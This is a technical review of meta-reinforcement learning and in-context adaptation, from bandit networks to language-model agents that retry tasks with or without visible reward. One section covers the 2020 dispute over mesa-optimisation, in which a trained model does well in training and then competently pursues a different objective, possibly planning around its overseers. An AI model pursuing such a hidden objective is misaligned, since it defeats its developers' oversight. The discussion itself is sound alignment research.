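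Two agents can behave similarly but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether one agent's internal states could stand in for the other's. In computer science, one machine *simulates* another if every state of the second translates into a state of the first, the translation stays correct after each new input, and the outputs agree. For example, one bandit player might keep a full list of results while another keeps only the count. Every list translates into a count, so the counting player can simulate the player with the list. The reverse fails, because a count of +1 could have come from many lists.

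The trained networks resembled the player with the list. The ideal agent simulated them very well, in both states and outputs. But when Mikulik and colleagues translated the ideal agent's belief into the network's memory, the network's outputs did not always match. They think the networks store more than they need, perhaps representing heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states. Training does not reward a compact memory. The test may also have added to the mismatch, since it set the remaining components of the network's memory to their average values.

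Claims that a network "contains" a belief need care, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had states that translated well into the ideal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which a large random network maps almost every history to a different memory state and so records the inputs without using them. A translator can recover the odds from that record. Stronger evidence for a belief is that the trained network's choices also match those the ideal agent makes from the translated state.

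The match depends on having enough memory. Mikulik and colleagues also trained agents that could see only the last few steps, and short windows hurt performance badly. In the two-machine bandit, an agent that remembers only its last pull can do no better than to stay after a win and switch after a loss. It picks the better arm 75% of the time from the second pull onwards, while the counting rule reaches 95% by the tenth. In some of Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, a window as long as the episode almost closed the gap, but in others performance levelled off before that.

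All 14 tasks have known solutions, which made the comparison possible. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it. They say the resulting imperfect agents need further study.

### The 2020 dispute

The dispute began when Adam Scholl reported on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of the two papers by Wang and colleagues. Botvinick said the researchers had started with one learning algorithm and seen a second emerge, which apparently surprised them. The conditions for this seemed very general: a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks.

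Scholl considered this a fairly clear example of *mesa-optimisation*. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one its training rewarded. Alignment researchers worry that such a model could perform well in training and then competently pursue a different objective. If mesa-optimisers arise whenever a few common conditions hold, the problem will be hard to avoid.

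Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory. The best policy in a bandit has to keep track of past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so nobody should be surprised when a trained network does this. He compared it to an agent that plays the video game Pong and looks at the ball before moving the paddle. He objected to readers treating an expected result as important new evidence. He did not object to the phrase "learning algorithm" and agreed that the learning took place in the activations.

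Scholl answered that the researchers knew reinforcement learning well and had still presented the effect as a discovery. Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that the effect would be obvious to specialists. He had a stronger argument about what the result implies about the network, which depends on the meaning of "search". If the word covers any process that adapts to what it observes, then every generally intelligent system trained this way is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and the bandit results add nothing. If it means a specific procedure that generates options and compares them, then we cannot tell from good behaviour on the training tasks whether the network uses it, because a network that had memorised good responses would behave the same way.

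Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term mesa-optimiser, took a similar view. He thought the result was not new and gave little evidence about the internal structure of models, and therefore about mesa-optimisation. He also argued that the adaptation was to be expected, because the training program can only update the weights after the agent has acted and received a reward. If good actions within an episode depend on learning, the network has to do that learning itself.

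Another participant pointed out that a training program can update the weights after every step, so those updates could do the learning instead. Hattori and colleagues later updated networks after every choice, and their results support this point to some extent. Hubinger's argument is strongest when updates are too slow or infrequent to help within the episode.

One commenter suggested that the learned policy might be as simple as choosing whichever option had given the best rewards over the last ten steps and occasionally picking at random. Gwern, who wrote *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the networks do more than this. Gwern argued that they perform amortised Bayesian inference and that their activations track the statistics an ideal player would need, citing the coin-toss network of Ortega and colleagues as evidence.

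The comparison by Mikulik and colleagues supports Gwern's view of what the memory contains. It does not show whether the network searches, because an agent with a precise belief can still choose by a very simple rule. In the two-machine bandit, checking the sign of the count is already optimal. Mikulik and colleagues' ideal bandit player also uses a simple rule. In principle it could choose an arm by working through every possible sequence of future results, but that takes far too long, so they calculated Gittins indices in advance and had the player compare two stored values. A network that matches this player's behaviour might look ahead, or it might do something closer to reading from a table.

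Scholl's best evidence for search was the two-stage task, in which a frozen network behaved as if it knew which action usually leads to which place. A planner would behave this way, but so would an agent following a short list of responses. One response would be to try B next if action A unexpectedly leads to place 2 and a reward follows, and a handful of similar responses would cover the other cases. Training on thousands of episodes with the same layout could produce either kind of agent. If training had not included layout changes, a better test would be to change the layout afterward and check whether the agent works out the consequences.

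### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski responded to the exchange by dividing mesa-optimisers into two kinds. In *mesa-search*, the trained network evaluates a range of possible actions or plans and picks one that scores well. In *mesa-control*, it steers towards a result without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on below a set temperature. The counting rule is a controller because it corrects its choice whenever the evidence changes sign, without evaluating any plans.

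A controller sounds less dangerous because it is less able to model its overseers and plan around them. Demski thought this was too reassuring, since a learned reinforcement learning algorithm might count as a controller and still adapt to new situations and produce behaviour nobody anticipated. Another participant doubted that the boundary between control and search would hold in practice, because a system built entirely from control-like parts might approximate search quite well.

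Demski also questioned whether the networks had learned to learn in any strong sense, and found no clear point at which applying a fixed pattern becomes learning. Demski used the weather as an example. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who knows this will predict a second wet day after the first, and nobody would call that learning. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, the forecaster will seem to get better at predicting rain as the spell goes on, while still applying one fixed pattern. If the patterns keep changing, a good forecaster has to detect which one currently holds, and its method begins to look like a general learning algorithm.

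He and others called the simple end of this range *task location*, where the agent works out which of several familiar tasks it is facing. The two-machine bandit involves only task location, since there are just two possibilities and training has covered both. Demski first called the results significant evidence of mesa-optimisation. After Shah's reply he thought they were only slight evidence, but thinking the matter through had still made him expect more trouble from models whose goals differ from those they were trained on.

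Ortega and colleagues give a separate reason to take unplanned adaptation seriously, showing that meta-training can happen even when nobody sets up a range of tasks. An agent with limited memory that watches one long stream of data must sooner or later return to an earlier memory state. Each return works like a reset, and the data that follows works like a new task, because the source of the data has usually changed by then. Continuing to update the agent on such a stream in effect meta-trains it, and the designers have little control over what it learns to adapt to. This supports Botvinick's claim that the conditions are common, but it does not mean that the resulting agent is a searcher.

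### What depends on the label

Whether adaptation continues after the weights are frozen does not depend on which description we use. In the two-machine bandit, "a learner that finds the better arm" and "a rule that checks the sign of a count" predict the same choices, so no experiment with that bandit could favour one description over the other.

The descriptions can lead to different expectations on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the arms swap roles after 50 pulls, which never happened in training. The count moves towards the better arm by half a point per pull on average, so by then it stands at about 25 and needs roughly another 50 pulls to get back to zero. Until it does, the agent keeps pulling what is now the worse arm, although a reader who thinks of it as a learner might expect it to switch after a few losses. A network trained on machines that swap would give less weight to old results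 and recover much sooner. A reader can predict this from the rule and the training tasks, but not from the word "learning" alone. The rule also shows that the adaptation depends on receiving results, since the count doesn't change without them.

For alignment, the important questions are whether the network plans and what it plans for, and the evidence for belief states doesn't settle either. An agent can use the reward it observes effectively without having that reward as its goal. In the counting rule, for example, a win is only information about which arm is better. If the last step of the rule were reversed, so that a positive count meant "pull right", the same count would lead the agent to the worse arm just as reliably. The training reward determined the direction of that step.

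## What happens when the agent can no longer see its reward?

An agent with frozen weights can keep adapting once its reward is hidden, but only if its other observations give it information about the task. In a bandit, only the reward provides that information. Wang and colleagues tested a network without a reward input, and it performed at chance on every bandit task, even though it still received its last action and the pull number.

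It is unclear from their brief account whether they trained a new network without the reward input or removed the input from a network already trained with it. Training without observing reward pushes a network to use any other clue it has, so chance performance would mean there were no useful clues. A network that loses the input only at test might fail even with good clues available, because it never had to rely on them during training.

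In these bandits, both versions of the test must give the same result. The agent's own choices and the pull number contain no information about which arm is better, so no policy can beat chance on average. The test confirms that the network needs reward in a bandit, but it does not show how a trained agent would perform without reward in a task that offers other clues.

A meta-trained agent may adapt poorly when its reward input suddenly goes blank, because a blank input is unlike anything in training unless the designers included blanks. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* that a fully learned way of adapting has no performance guarantee on inputs unlike those in training. Their experiments changed the tasks but not the reward input. They trained a simulated four-legged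 robot to run in directions covering three quarters of a circle, then tested it on the remaining quarter. Every method they tried got worse as the test directions moved away from the training ones.

### Missing, false and noisy rewards

In the bandit with linked arms, one arm wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. When rewards are visible, an ideal player either triples the odds that the left arm is better or divides them by three after each result.

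If the input marks every result as missing and the player understands the mark, the odds stay at 1:1. The player has no reason to prefer either arm and averages 0.5 per pull.

Now suppose the input is stuck at zero, which is also the code for a loss in this game, and the player reads each zero as a loss. A loss on the left moves the odds to 1:3, so the player switches to the right. A loss there moves the odds back to 1:1, and the tie goes to the left. The player therefore alternates between a 0.75 arm and a 0.25 arm, for an average of 0.5, which is no more than a random player earns. An onlooker might still think it was learning, because its belief changes after every pull.

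If the reward input is stuck at one instead, every pull looks like a win, so the player stays with the left arm. After ten pulls, it puts the odds that left is the better arm at 59,049 to 1. Left is better on only half of the machines, so the player gets 0.75 per pull on that half and 0.25 on the rest, which again averages 0.5.

The table adds two milder faults and shows how often the player picks the better arm on its tenth pull.

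| Reward input | What the player does | Better arm on pull 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True results | Follows the count | 95% |
| One result in five reversed at random | Follows the count | 83% |
| One result in ten shown at random, the rest marked missing | Follows the count, which rarely moves | 66% |
| Always marked missing | Has no preference | 50% |
| Always 0, and believed | Alternates between arms | 50% |
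| Always 1, and believed | Stays with the first arm | 50% |

Rare or noisy rewards slow adaptation but don't end it. When one result in five is reversed, the good arm appears to win 65% of the time and the bad arm 35%. The better arm still usually has the higher count of apparent wins, and a player unaware of the reversals makes the same choices as one who knows about them, though with too much confidence. If half of the results were reversed, they would give no information about which arm is better.

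Delaying the results does little harm if the player knows about the delay. A player that doesn't know each result arrives one pull late will credit the result to the wrong arm whenever it has just switched arms.

### A cue in place of the reward

Each arm now has a light. Before every pull, one light comes on, and 90% of the time it is the one on the better arm. The rewards are still marked as missing.

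A light on the left arm now multiplies the odds that left is the better arm by nine, as much as two wins there would. The player's best policy is to choose whichever arm has lit up more often. Following this policy, the player picks the better arm 90% of the time on the first pull, 97% on the third and 99% on the fifth. Its expected reward per pull rises from 0.70 to almost 0.75, which still counts as in-context adaptation even though the player never observes a reward.

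Reward is still necessary during training. A network would learn to follow the lights because doing so earned reward, and the outer loop stored that connection in its weights. If the lights had marked the worse arm on half of the training machines, a run of left lights would not show which arm was better. The player would then need to see some rewards to find out what the lights meant.

A false reward can also do more damage than a missing one. If the lights are right only 70% of the time and rewards are marked missing, the player takes longer but eventually settles on the better arm. If the reward input is stuck at zero instead, every pull counts as a false loss for the chosen arm, and that loss outweighs a light. Whenever the player starts to favour an arm, the false losses push it back towards even odds, so it never settles. Lights that are right 90% of the time give strong enough evidence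 to overcome the false losses.

We can state the general rule by extending Bayes' rule to tasks with other observations:

$$b_{t+1}(m)\;\propto\;b_t(m)\;P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,m)\;P(r_t\mid x_t,a_t,x_{t+1},m)$$

The symbols mean the same as before, and $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The formula assumes that each observation shows the full state of the environment except which task the agent is in.

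Hiding the reward removes the last factor, the one for reward, from the agent's belief update. If the tasks differ only in what earns reward, the factor for the next observation is the same for every task, so the agent's belief about the task does not change. If the tasks differ only in how the surroundings respond, the reward factor is the same for every task, so the agent loses no information when the reward is hidden. To keep adapting, the agent needs continued information about the task, and reward is one source of it.

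Beck and colleagues point out that the agent only has to identify the differences between tasks that change the best policy. For example, a robot chef can ignore differences in oxygen levels between kitchens.

### Learning from how the surroundings respond

When tasks differ only in their dynamics, meaning how the surroundings respond to actions, designers can leave reward out of the inner loop from the start, as with the robot chef. Beck and colleagues explain that the inner loop can still learn to increase reward by increasing things that correlate with it. A memory-based agent can do this without modification if its other inputs correlate with reward, but a MAML-type agent needs modification because it normally computes its weight updates from rewards.

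*NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) replaced the reward in that update. In its simplest test, an agent has to move across a plane from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and in each task the program rotates all of the agent's moves by a fixed, unknown angle. If the agent tries to go right and moves up instead, it can tell without seeing a reward that the rotation is a quarter turn.

NoRML trains a second network, $A_\psi$, which receives the state before a move, the move itself and the state after it. Its output sets how strongly the update should encourage or discourage that move:

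$$\theta'=\theta+\theta_{\text{offset}}+\alpha\sum_t w_t\,g_t,\qquad w_t=A_\psi(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the second network's output for the move at step $t$, $g_t$ is the change in the agent's weights that would make that move more likely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The offset is the same fixed shift for all tasks. It lets the agent explore before the update and act more steadily after it. The outer loop uses true rewards to train $A_\psi$, so the second network works as a stored substitute for reward.

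NoRML's substitute for the reward sometimes worked better than the reward itself. When the reward in the point task was −1 per step until the agent got close to the target, MAML did badly even with access to the rewards, while NoRML still learned to encourage moves towards the target. In another test, a simulated cheetah sometimes had the signals to its two hip motors swapped. NoRML adapted reasonably well after one attempt, while MAML needed at least five. The cheetah test is weaker evidence that adaptation was necessary, because a single policy trained on both wirings earned similar rewards, although it ran less steadily. By contrast, no single policy was good enough in a pole-balancing task with a faulty angle sensor.

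*Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2025) builds on NoRML to get more out of a small amount of experience. It adds a network trained to predict the next state in a new task from a few observed moves. In the point task, the agent makes one real attempt, the network generates 24 simulated ones, and the program applies NoRML's update to all 25. The table compares total rewards after the update, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

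| Task | Real experience | NoRML | Ada and Ugur's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point agent | 1 attempt | −11.49 ± 1.44 | −1.02 ± 0.09 |
| Pole balancing | 5 steps | 145 ± 49 | 424 ± 40 |
| Pole balancing | 50 steps | 239 ± 56 | 427 ± 43 |
| Two-legged walker | 1 attempt | 1,609 ± 317 | 1,845 ± 339 |

With 25 real attempts at the point task, NoRML scored −1.20 ± 0.12, about the same as the new method scored with one attempt. The new method's advantage is clear in the point and pole tasks, but the intervals overlap for the walker. NoRML's poor result from a single attempt at the point task suggests that its success with the cheetah, which had only two possible wirings, doesn't extend to every task.

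Like MAML, both methods adapt by changing weights. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method that Ada and Ugur describe, better fits the definition of in-context adaptation. RMA first trains a walking policy that receives a summary of the hidden properties of its surroundings, then trains a second module to estimate this summary from the robot's recent states and actions. A real legged robot has no access to the hidden properties, so its policy uses the module's estimate instead. The robot can then adjust within an episode without observing reward, relying on the effects of its own movements as the bandit player relied on the lights.

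### When the substitute signal is wrong

Another approach is to keep updating the weights after deployment using a signal that the agent can compute for itself. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained agents with camera input on two objectives at once, the usual reward and a task with a known answer, such as working out which action the agent took between two successive images. Both objectives shared the part of the network that processes images. After deployment, the agent no longer had the reward and updated its weights once per time step using only the second task.

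The updates improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments, which had changes such as different colours, backgrounds and lighting. In one test, a real robot arm had to push a cube across a patterned tablecloth that also increased friction. Its success rate rose from 16 to 22 of 25 runs (64% to 88%). The sample is small, but the updates also helped in the other two versions of the pushing task. In simulated tests ten times as long as the usual episode, they improved performance on six of seven tasks and did little harm on the seventh.

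The choice of puzzle mattered a great deal. In a maze where agents collected objects, Hansen and colleagues compared training the network to predict actions with training it to predict how far an image had been rotated. The table gives average scores without and with updates during deployment.

| What changed in the maze | Rotation puzzle | Action prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | −206 → −74 | −302 → −428 |
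| Floor | −294 → −209 | −47 → −530 |
| Ceiling | 128 → 281 | 166 → −508 |
| Lights | −84 → 312 | 239 → −460 |

These scores vary a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But in all four cases the rotation puzzle helped and action prediction hurt, sometimes by hundreds of points. Hansen and colleagues think a puzzle helps only if the features it teaches are closely enough related to the main task. Once the reward is gone, the agent has no way to check this, so its updates can make it better at the puzzle and worse at the maze without it being able to tell.

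Later work on visual changes suggests what reward would have added. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts a model that removes visual clutter from an agent's observations. In tests with distracting video backgrounds, this method had the best average performance of the adaptation methods compared, even without reward, and adding reward improved its performance considerably. Reward helped the model preserve small details that matter for the task, such as the ball in a catching game or the pole in a balancing game. A signal based on images alone gives little indication that a few pixels of ball matter more than the background.

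### Connections that change without reward

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, did without a puzzle as well. They used Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins. Their rule for the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ was

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(A\,o_i o_j+B\,o_i+C\,o_j+D),$$

where $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the activities of the units. Each connection has its own values of $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The outer loop adjusts these values by trying many slightly different sets and moving towards those that earn more reward over an episode. During the episode itself the network receives no reward. Its weights start at random and change at every step according to the rule.

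In a car-racing game, the best Hebbian network scored 872 ± 11 over 100 drives, against 711 ± 16 for the best network with fixed weights. Najarro and Risi also trained both kinds of network to control a simulated four-legged robot, first with its body intact and also with its right front leg damaged, then tested them with the left front leg damaged. The Hebbian network adapted to the new damage, but the fixed-weight network did not.

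The robot is a better test of adaptation than the racing game, where much of the early change is probably the network rebuilding a driving skill that its Hebbian rules already encode. The comparison with fixed networks also favours Hebbian learning, because those networks were simple and had no memory, so they could not adapt. A recurrent network that received the same body sensors might have adapted too.

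The weights of these networks behave partly like activations. They change during an episode but start afresh in the next one, as a recurrent network's activations do after a memory reset. The rules, which the outer loop trained, stay frozen. Unlike the agents that Wang and colleagues trained, these networks never receive reward as an input, so hiding the reward after training would change nothing.

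### When only the goal differs

None of these methods helps if tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their goals. A robot in a maze with a hidden target can learn the layout by moving around, but it can't infer the target's location from the layout. It needs some feedback about the goal, which may be less frequent than the training reward or come in another form.

The agent may still see sparse rewards. If it trains with sparse rewards in its input, it can learn to use the few it will get. If the rewards used to train it are also sparse, designers can relabel its experience, as Beck and colleagues describe. An attempt that missed its target may have reached another task's target, and the training program can reuse it as a success at that task.

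Preferences can also replace reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains transformers to adapt in context from preference feedback, which identifies the better option without scoring any of them. The agent receives only preferences, both in pretraining and on new tasks, and the experimenters use the true reward only to define the tasks and measure the results. In the linked bandit, a judgement about which arm is better would be exactly as informative as the result of one pull if it were right three times in four. The method doesn't need a numerical reward, but someone still has to provide feedback on each new task.

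Some transformer agents routinely lose an input that depends on reward. In training they receive the *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come in a recorded attempt. Moeini and colleagues explain that designers have to estimate this number on a new task because nobody knows it in advance. Losing it is less severe than having the reward input go blank, because designers expect the loss and can prepare a replacement.

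*From Memories to Maps* (2025) sets the reward to zero in every remembered step of a transformer's context and examines how the model represents locations in grid worlds and branching mazes. The difference it reports is that, with real rewards, the model sometimes placed the rewarded location further from the others. This test compared plots of the model's activations and did not measure performance. This suggests that a transformer can still build a map from its observations without reward, but the map may no longer distinguish the place the model is supposed to reach.

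## Do language-model agents adapt without a reward signal?

Language-model agents can improve over repeated attempts without seeing a numerical score, but most experiments still give them some other feedback on how they did. A language model learns to predict text by training on a large amount of it, and an agent built on one acts by writing commands, such as a move in a game or a search query. The agent's context window serves as its memory, so the memory reset consists of emptying that window.

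Language-model agents are harder to study than the bandit players for two reasons. First, pretraining on text already lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, so an agent may be able to adapt before any meta-training. Second, an agent may receive other feedback besides a numerical reward, such as an error message, a description of what its last action did, or a *reflection*, which is a note the agent wrote about its last attempt. This other feedback remains when the reward is removed and, as in the bandit with lights, may be informative enough for the agent to keep adapting.

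### Three reasons for a better second attempt

An agent that fails and then succeeds may have used the reward, may have used other feedback, or may just have been luckier the second time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail and then succeed with an identical prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

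$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.4$, this gives 40% for one attempt, 64% for two and 78% for three, although the agent has learned nothing. Retrying adds less when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the others gains nothing from extra attempts.

The choice of measure matters because "solved within three attempts" and "best score so far" can both rise through luck alone. The average score on each separate attempt does not rise this way, as long as every task gets every attempt.

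*Meta-TTL* (2026) scores each attempt an agent makes and gives later attempts more weight, so a point on the third attempt counts three times as much as a point on the first. Its method rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. The outer loop also edits text, proposing new guidance for the rewriting and keeping a proposal only if it improves results on validation tasks.

An experimenter can separate the effect of the reward from that of other feedback by keeping the record of past attempts and changing only the reward written beside each one.

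### How LaMer trains across attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the two-loop method to a language model in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They called their version LaMer.

1. The agent attempts a task by writing actions and reading their results.
2. If it fails, a prompt asks it to work out what went wrong and write a better plan.
3. The record of the attempt and the reflection go into the context, and the agent starts the same task again from the same initial state.
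4. The episode ends when the agent succeeds or has used three attempts.
5. The outer loop updates the weights, giving each action credit for rewards in later attempts as well as its own.

At test, the agent goes through the first four steps with its weights frozen.

Ordinary reinforcement learning for language agents treats attempts at a task as independent and credits each one with its own result. In LaMer, the credit for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

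$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward for the whole of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts, which are numbered from zero. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much a later attempt counts.

The agent gets a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose it fails twice and then succeeds, with $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ at its default of 0.6. Ignoring the discount within attempts, the third attempt gets 10 in credit, the second gets 6 and the first gets 3.6. A failed attempt therefore gets more credit when a later attempt succeeds than when none does. Immediate success still gets the most credit, so the agent has no incentive to fail on purpose. Training also credits each reflection with the reward from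 the next attempt.

A factor of 0.6 worked best in two of the three main test environments, but 0.9 worked better in MineSweeper, where early clicks uncover information.

### LaMer's results

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. In Sokoban, the model had to push boxes onto targets on a fully visible grid. In MineSweeper, it had to clear a 6-by-6 board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, it had to find a product matching a description in a simulated online shop.

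They compared LaMer with untrained models and with four ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, of which GiGPO did best. The untrained baselines included Reflexion, which prompts the model to reflect between attempts but doesn't train it to do so. LaMer and the reinforcement learning baselines used the same number of attempts per weight update. The table shows success rates on the first attempt and within three attempts.

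| Method | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reflection | 6.8% → 12.9% | 4.5% → 8.6% | 1.4% → 2.3% |
| Untrained, with Reflexion | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
| GiGPO | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat GiGPO by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures. On the first attempt, LaMer was barely ahead on Sokoban and behind on the other two, so nearly all of its lead came from later attempts.

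Reflection made almost no difference to the untrained model. Agents trained with GiGPO also gained little when Jiang and colleagues gave them past records and reflections at test time. Their success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper but fell to 74.0% on Webshop. Agents apparently need to be trained to use this memory well.

Some of LaMer's benefit comes from better first attempts rather than adaptation. With a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer solved 17.6% of Sokoban puzzles on the first attempt and 20.3% within three, against 5.9% and 6.3% for GiGPO. Most of that lead was present on the first attempt, before the agent had anything to reflect on. LaMer also did better on two kinds of household chore absent from its training, with success rates of 81.0% against 58.1% and 50.2% against 36.0%. Those results are not broken down by attempt, so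 better first attempts could account for them.

### What the agent sees after a failure

The published prompts contain no numerical reward. The agent sees the results of its actions, and the reflection prompt includes a record of the attempt followed by the sentence "The task is NOT successfully completed." In Sokoban and MineSweeper, the prompt also shows the final board. Because each attempt restarts from the same state, a mine that ended the first attempt is in the same place in the second, and the agent can avoid it without being given a score.

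The agent still finds out whether it succeeded. The training reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, so the sentence reporting the outcome contains the same information as the reward would. No ablation (a test that removes one part of the method) removes that sentence.

LaMer requests a reflection only after a failure, so an agent trained without the sentence could still learn that a request to reflect means it has failed. A proper test would also request reflections and further attempts after successes. In practical use, LaMer also needs someone or something to check for success to determine when to stop.

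Jiang and colleagues did vary what the agent remembers. The table shows success within three attempts.

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attempts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

They suggest that reflections alone work best because they are shorter and more focused. But a reflection can be useful without being well reasoned, since training rewards it when the next attempt goes well. In one of their MineSweeper examples, the agent recommends a cell because it touches no revealed cells, then says that it touches a revealed 2.

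It is unclear how much of LaMer's improvement across attempts is luck. An agent without memory that had a 44.1% chance of solving any MineSweeper board on each attempt would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than LaMer's 74.4%. Some boards are harder than others, so retrying alone must add less than this, but the published results do not show how much less.

The comparison with GiGPO does not establish adaptation either, because LaMer's attempts at a given task varied more than those of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and more varied attempts are more likely to include a success by luck. The memory comparison is better evidence, because pure luck would not depend on what the agent remembers. But Jiang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of memory, so the agents may also have differed in other ways. They do not report running the trained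 LaMer agent with its memory emptied between attempts, which would directly measure the effect of retrying.

### Reflecting without knowing the result

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closer to withholding the outcome from the agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their agent, MR-Search, answers factual questions with a search engine. After each answer, right or wrong, it gets the same prompt to reflect and try again. During training, a program scores every answer against the correct one. At test, the agent gets no score or other indication of whether it was right.

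The training program compares each answer's score with the average for the same attempt number in other runs on the same question. It adds up these differences from the current attempt onward, so an early search gets credit for a better answer later. Xiao and colleagues also tried setting the training reward for exploratory attempts to zero, as Stadie and colleagues had done in E-RL². This helped on a dataset that requires many searches.

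MR-Search achieved an average relative improvement of 9.2% to 19.3% over earlier methods. Xiao and colleagues also compared it with two versions of Search-R1, a search agent not trained across attempts. One version reflected and tried again, and the other gave several independent answers and kept the most common one. MR-Search beat both, and its accuracy grew with more rounds of reflection, so neither the reflection prompt nor extra answers alone can explain its advantage.

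MR-Search still has plenty of other feedback. A page of search results may contradict its answer or show that it looked up the wrong person, and the agent can detect this without a score. Training presumably taught it which signs to act on, much as the bandit player learned to follow the lights.

Other recent methods still give the agent rewards. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their agents write no reflections and get three attempts at each game, while earlier observations, actions and rewards stay in the context. A trained model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, on the two unfamiliar games.

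Lin and colleagues used new games because success on familiar ones could come from memorising the environment. They also report success on each attempt separately, which makes luck easier to rule out. Their results are weaker evidence about the reward itself, since Mastermind's feedback on each guess helps an agent whether or not it sees a score. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against other players. Its agent faces the same opponent several times and stores reflections between games, while the training reward comes from the final game. Losing an early game to learn about the opponent therefore doesn't lower the agent's training reward.

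### Changing only the reward

Research on rewards given in a language model's context began with models that had not been trained on such rewards. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) tested whether language models could learn to classify text from rewards for their own guesses. The results depended heavily on the method. In one test with a Llama model, the simplest version stayed at about 2% accuracy, while a version called Stochastic rose from 3% to 58%. The estimated upper limit was 78%.

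Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, extended the idea to puzzles, writing and science tasks. After each attempt, they added the model's response and a number labelled "Reward" to the next prompt. In some prompts, they also asked the model to explore something new or build on its best responses.

In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems with a single short solution. With up to 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct one, it solved 49%. When the prompt included its past attempts and their rewards, it solved 90% within 50 attempts. Retrying accounts for about half of the improvement from 6% to 90%. GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24, so the improvement needed no outside reward.

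Song and colleagues tested whether the reward values mattered by setting them all to zero in one condition. In another, they withheld the rewards and asked only for responses unlike the earlier ones. They report that performance dropped without the reward. Neither control cleanly isolates the reward's effect. The model can take zeros to mean that every attempt failed, just as a stuck reward input misled the bandit player. The other condition also changed the instructions, so the constant request for something different may have caused some of the drop.

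Their test with scientific abstracts is more convincing. The model tried to reproduce abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. It received a score for how much of the real wording it had recovered, and this score was its main source of information about the missing words. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent sampling and Reflexion soon levelled off.

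Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (also listed as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*), ran a cleaner comparison and found little effect. They gave models true, flipped, random or no rewards, and compared these conditions with independent attempts that had no memory. Each test used 40 tasks from one of two coding benchmarks or from ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments.

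All four conditions clearly outperformed independent attempts, including the one that gave the best attempts the lowest rewards. On ScienceWorld, where final scores spanned about 80 points, the true-reward condition scored 1.96 points higher than the no-reward condition, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.73 to 10.64. True rewards may therefore have helped moderately or not at all.

In these experiments each model built up its own history, so the records could differ between conditions. Kwon and colleagues repeated the coding tests on six models with identical records, varying only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 147 did better than independent attempts, and only 14 of those did better with true rewards than with both random and flipped ones. However, ties counted against the reward, so a problem that a model solved equally well in every condition could not show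 an effect.

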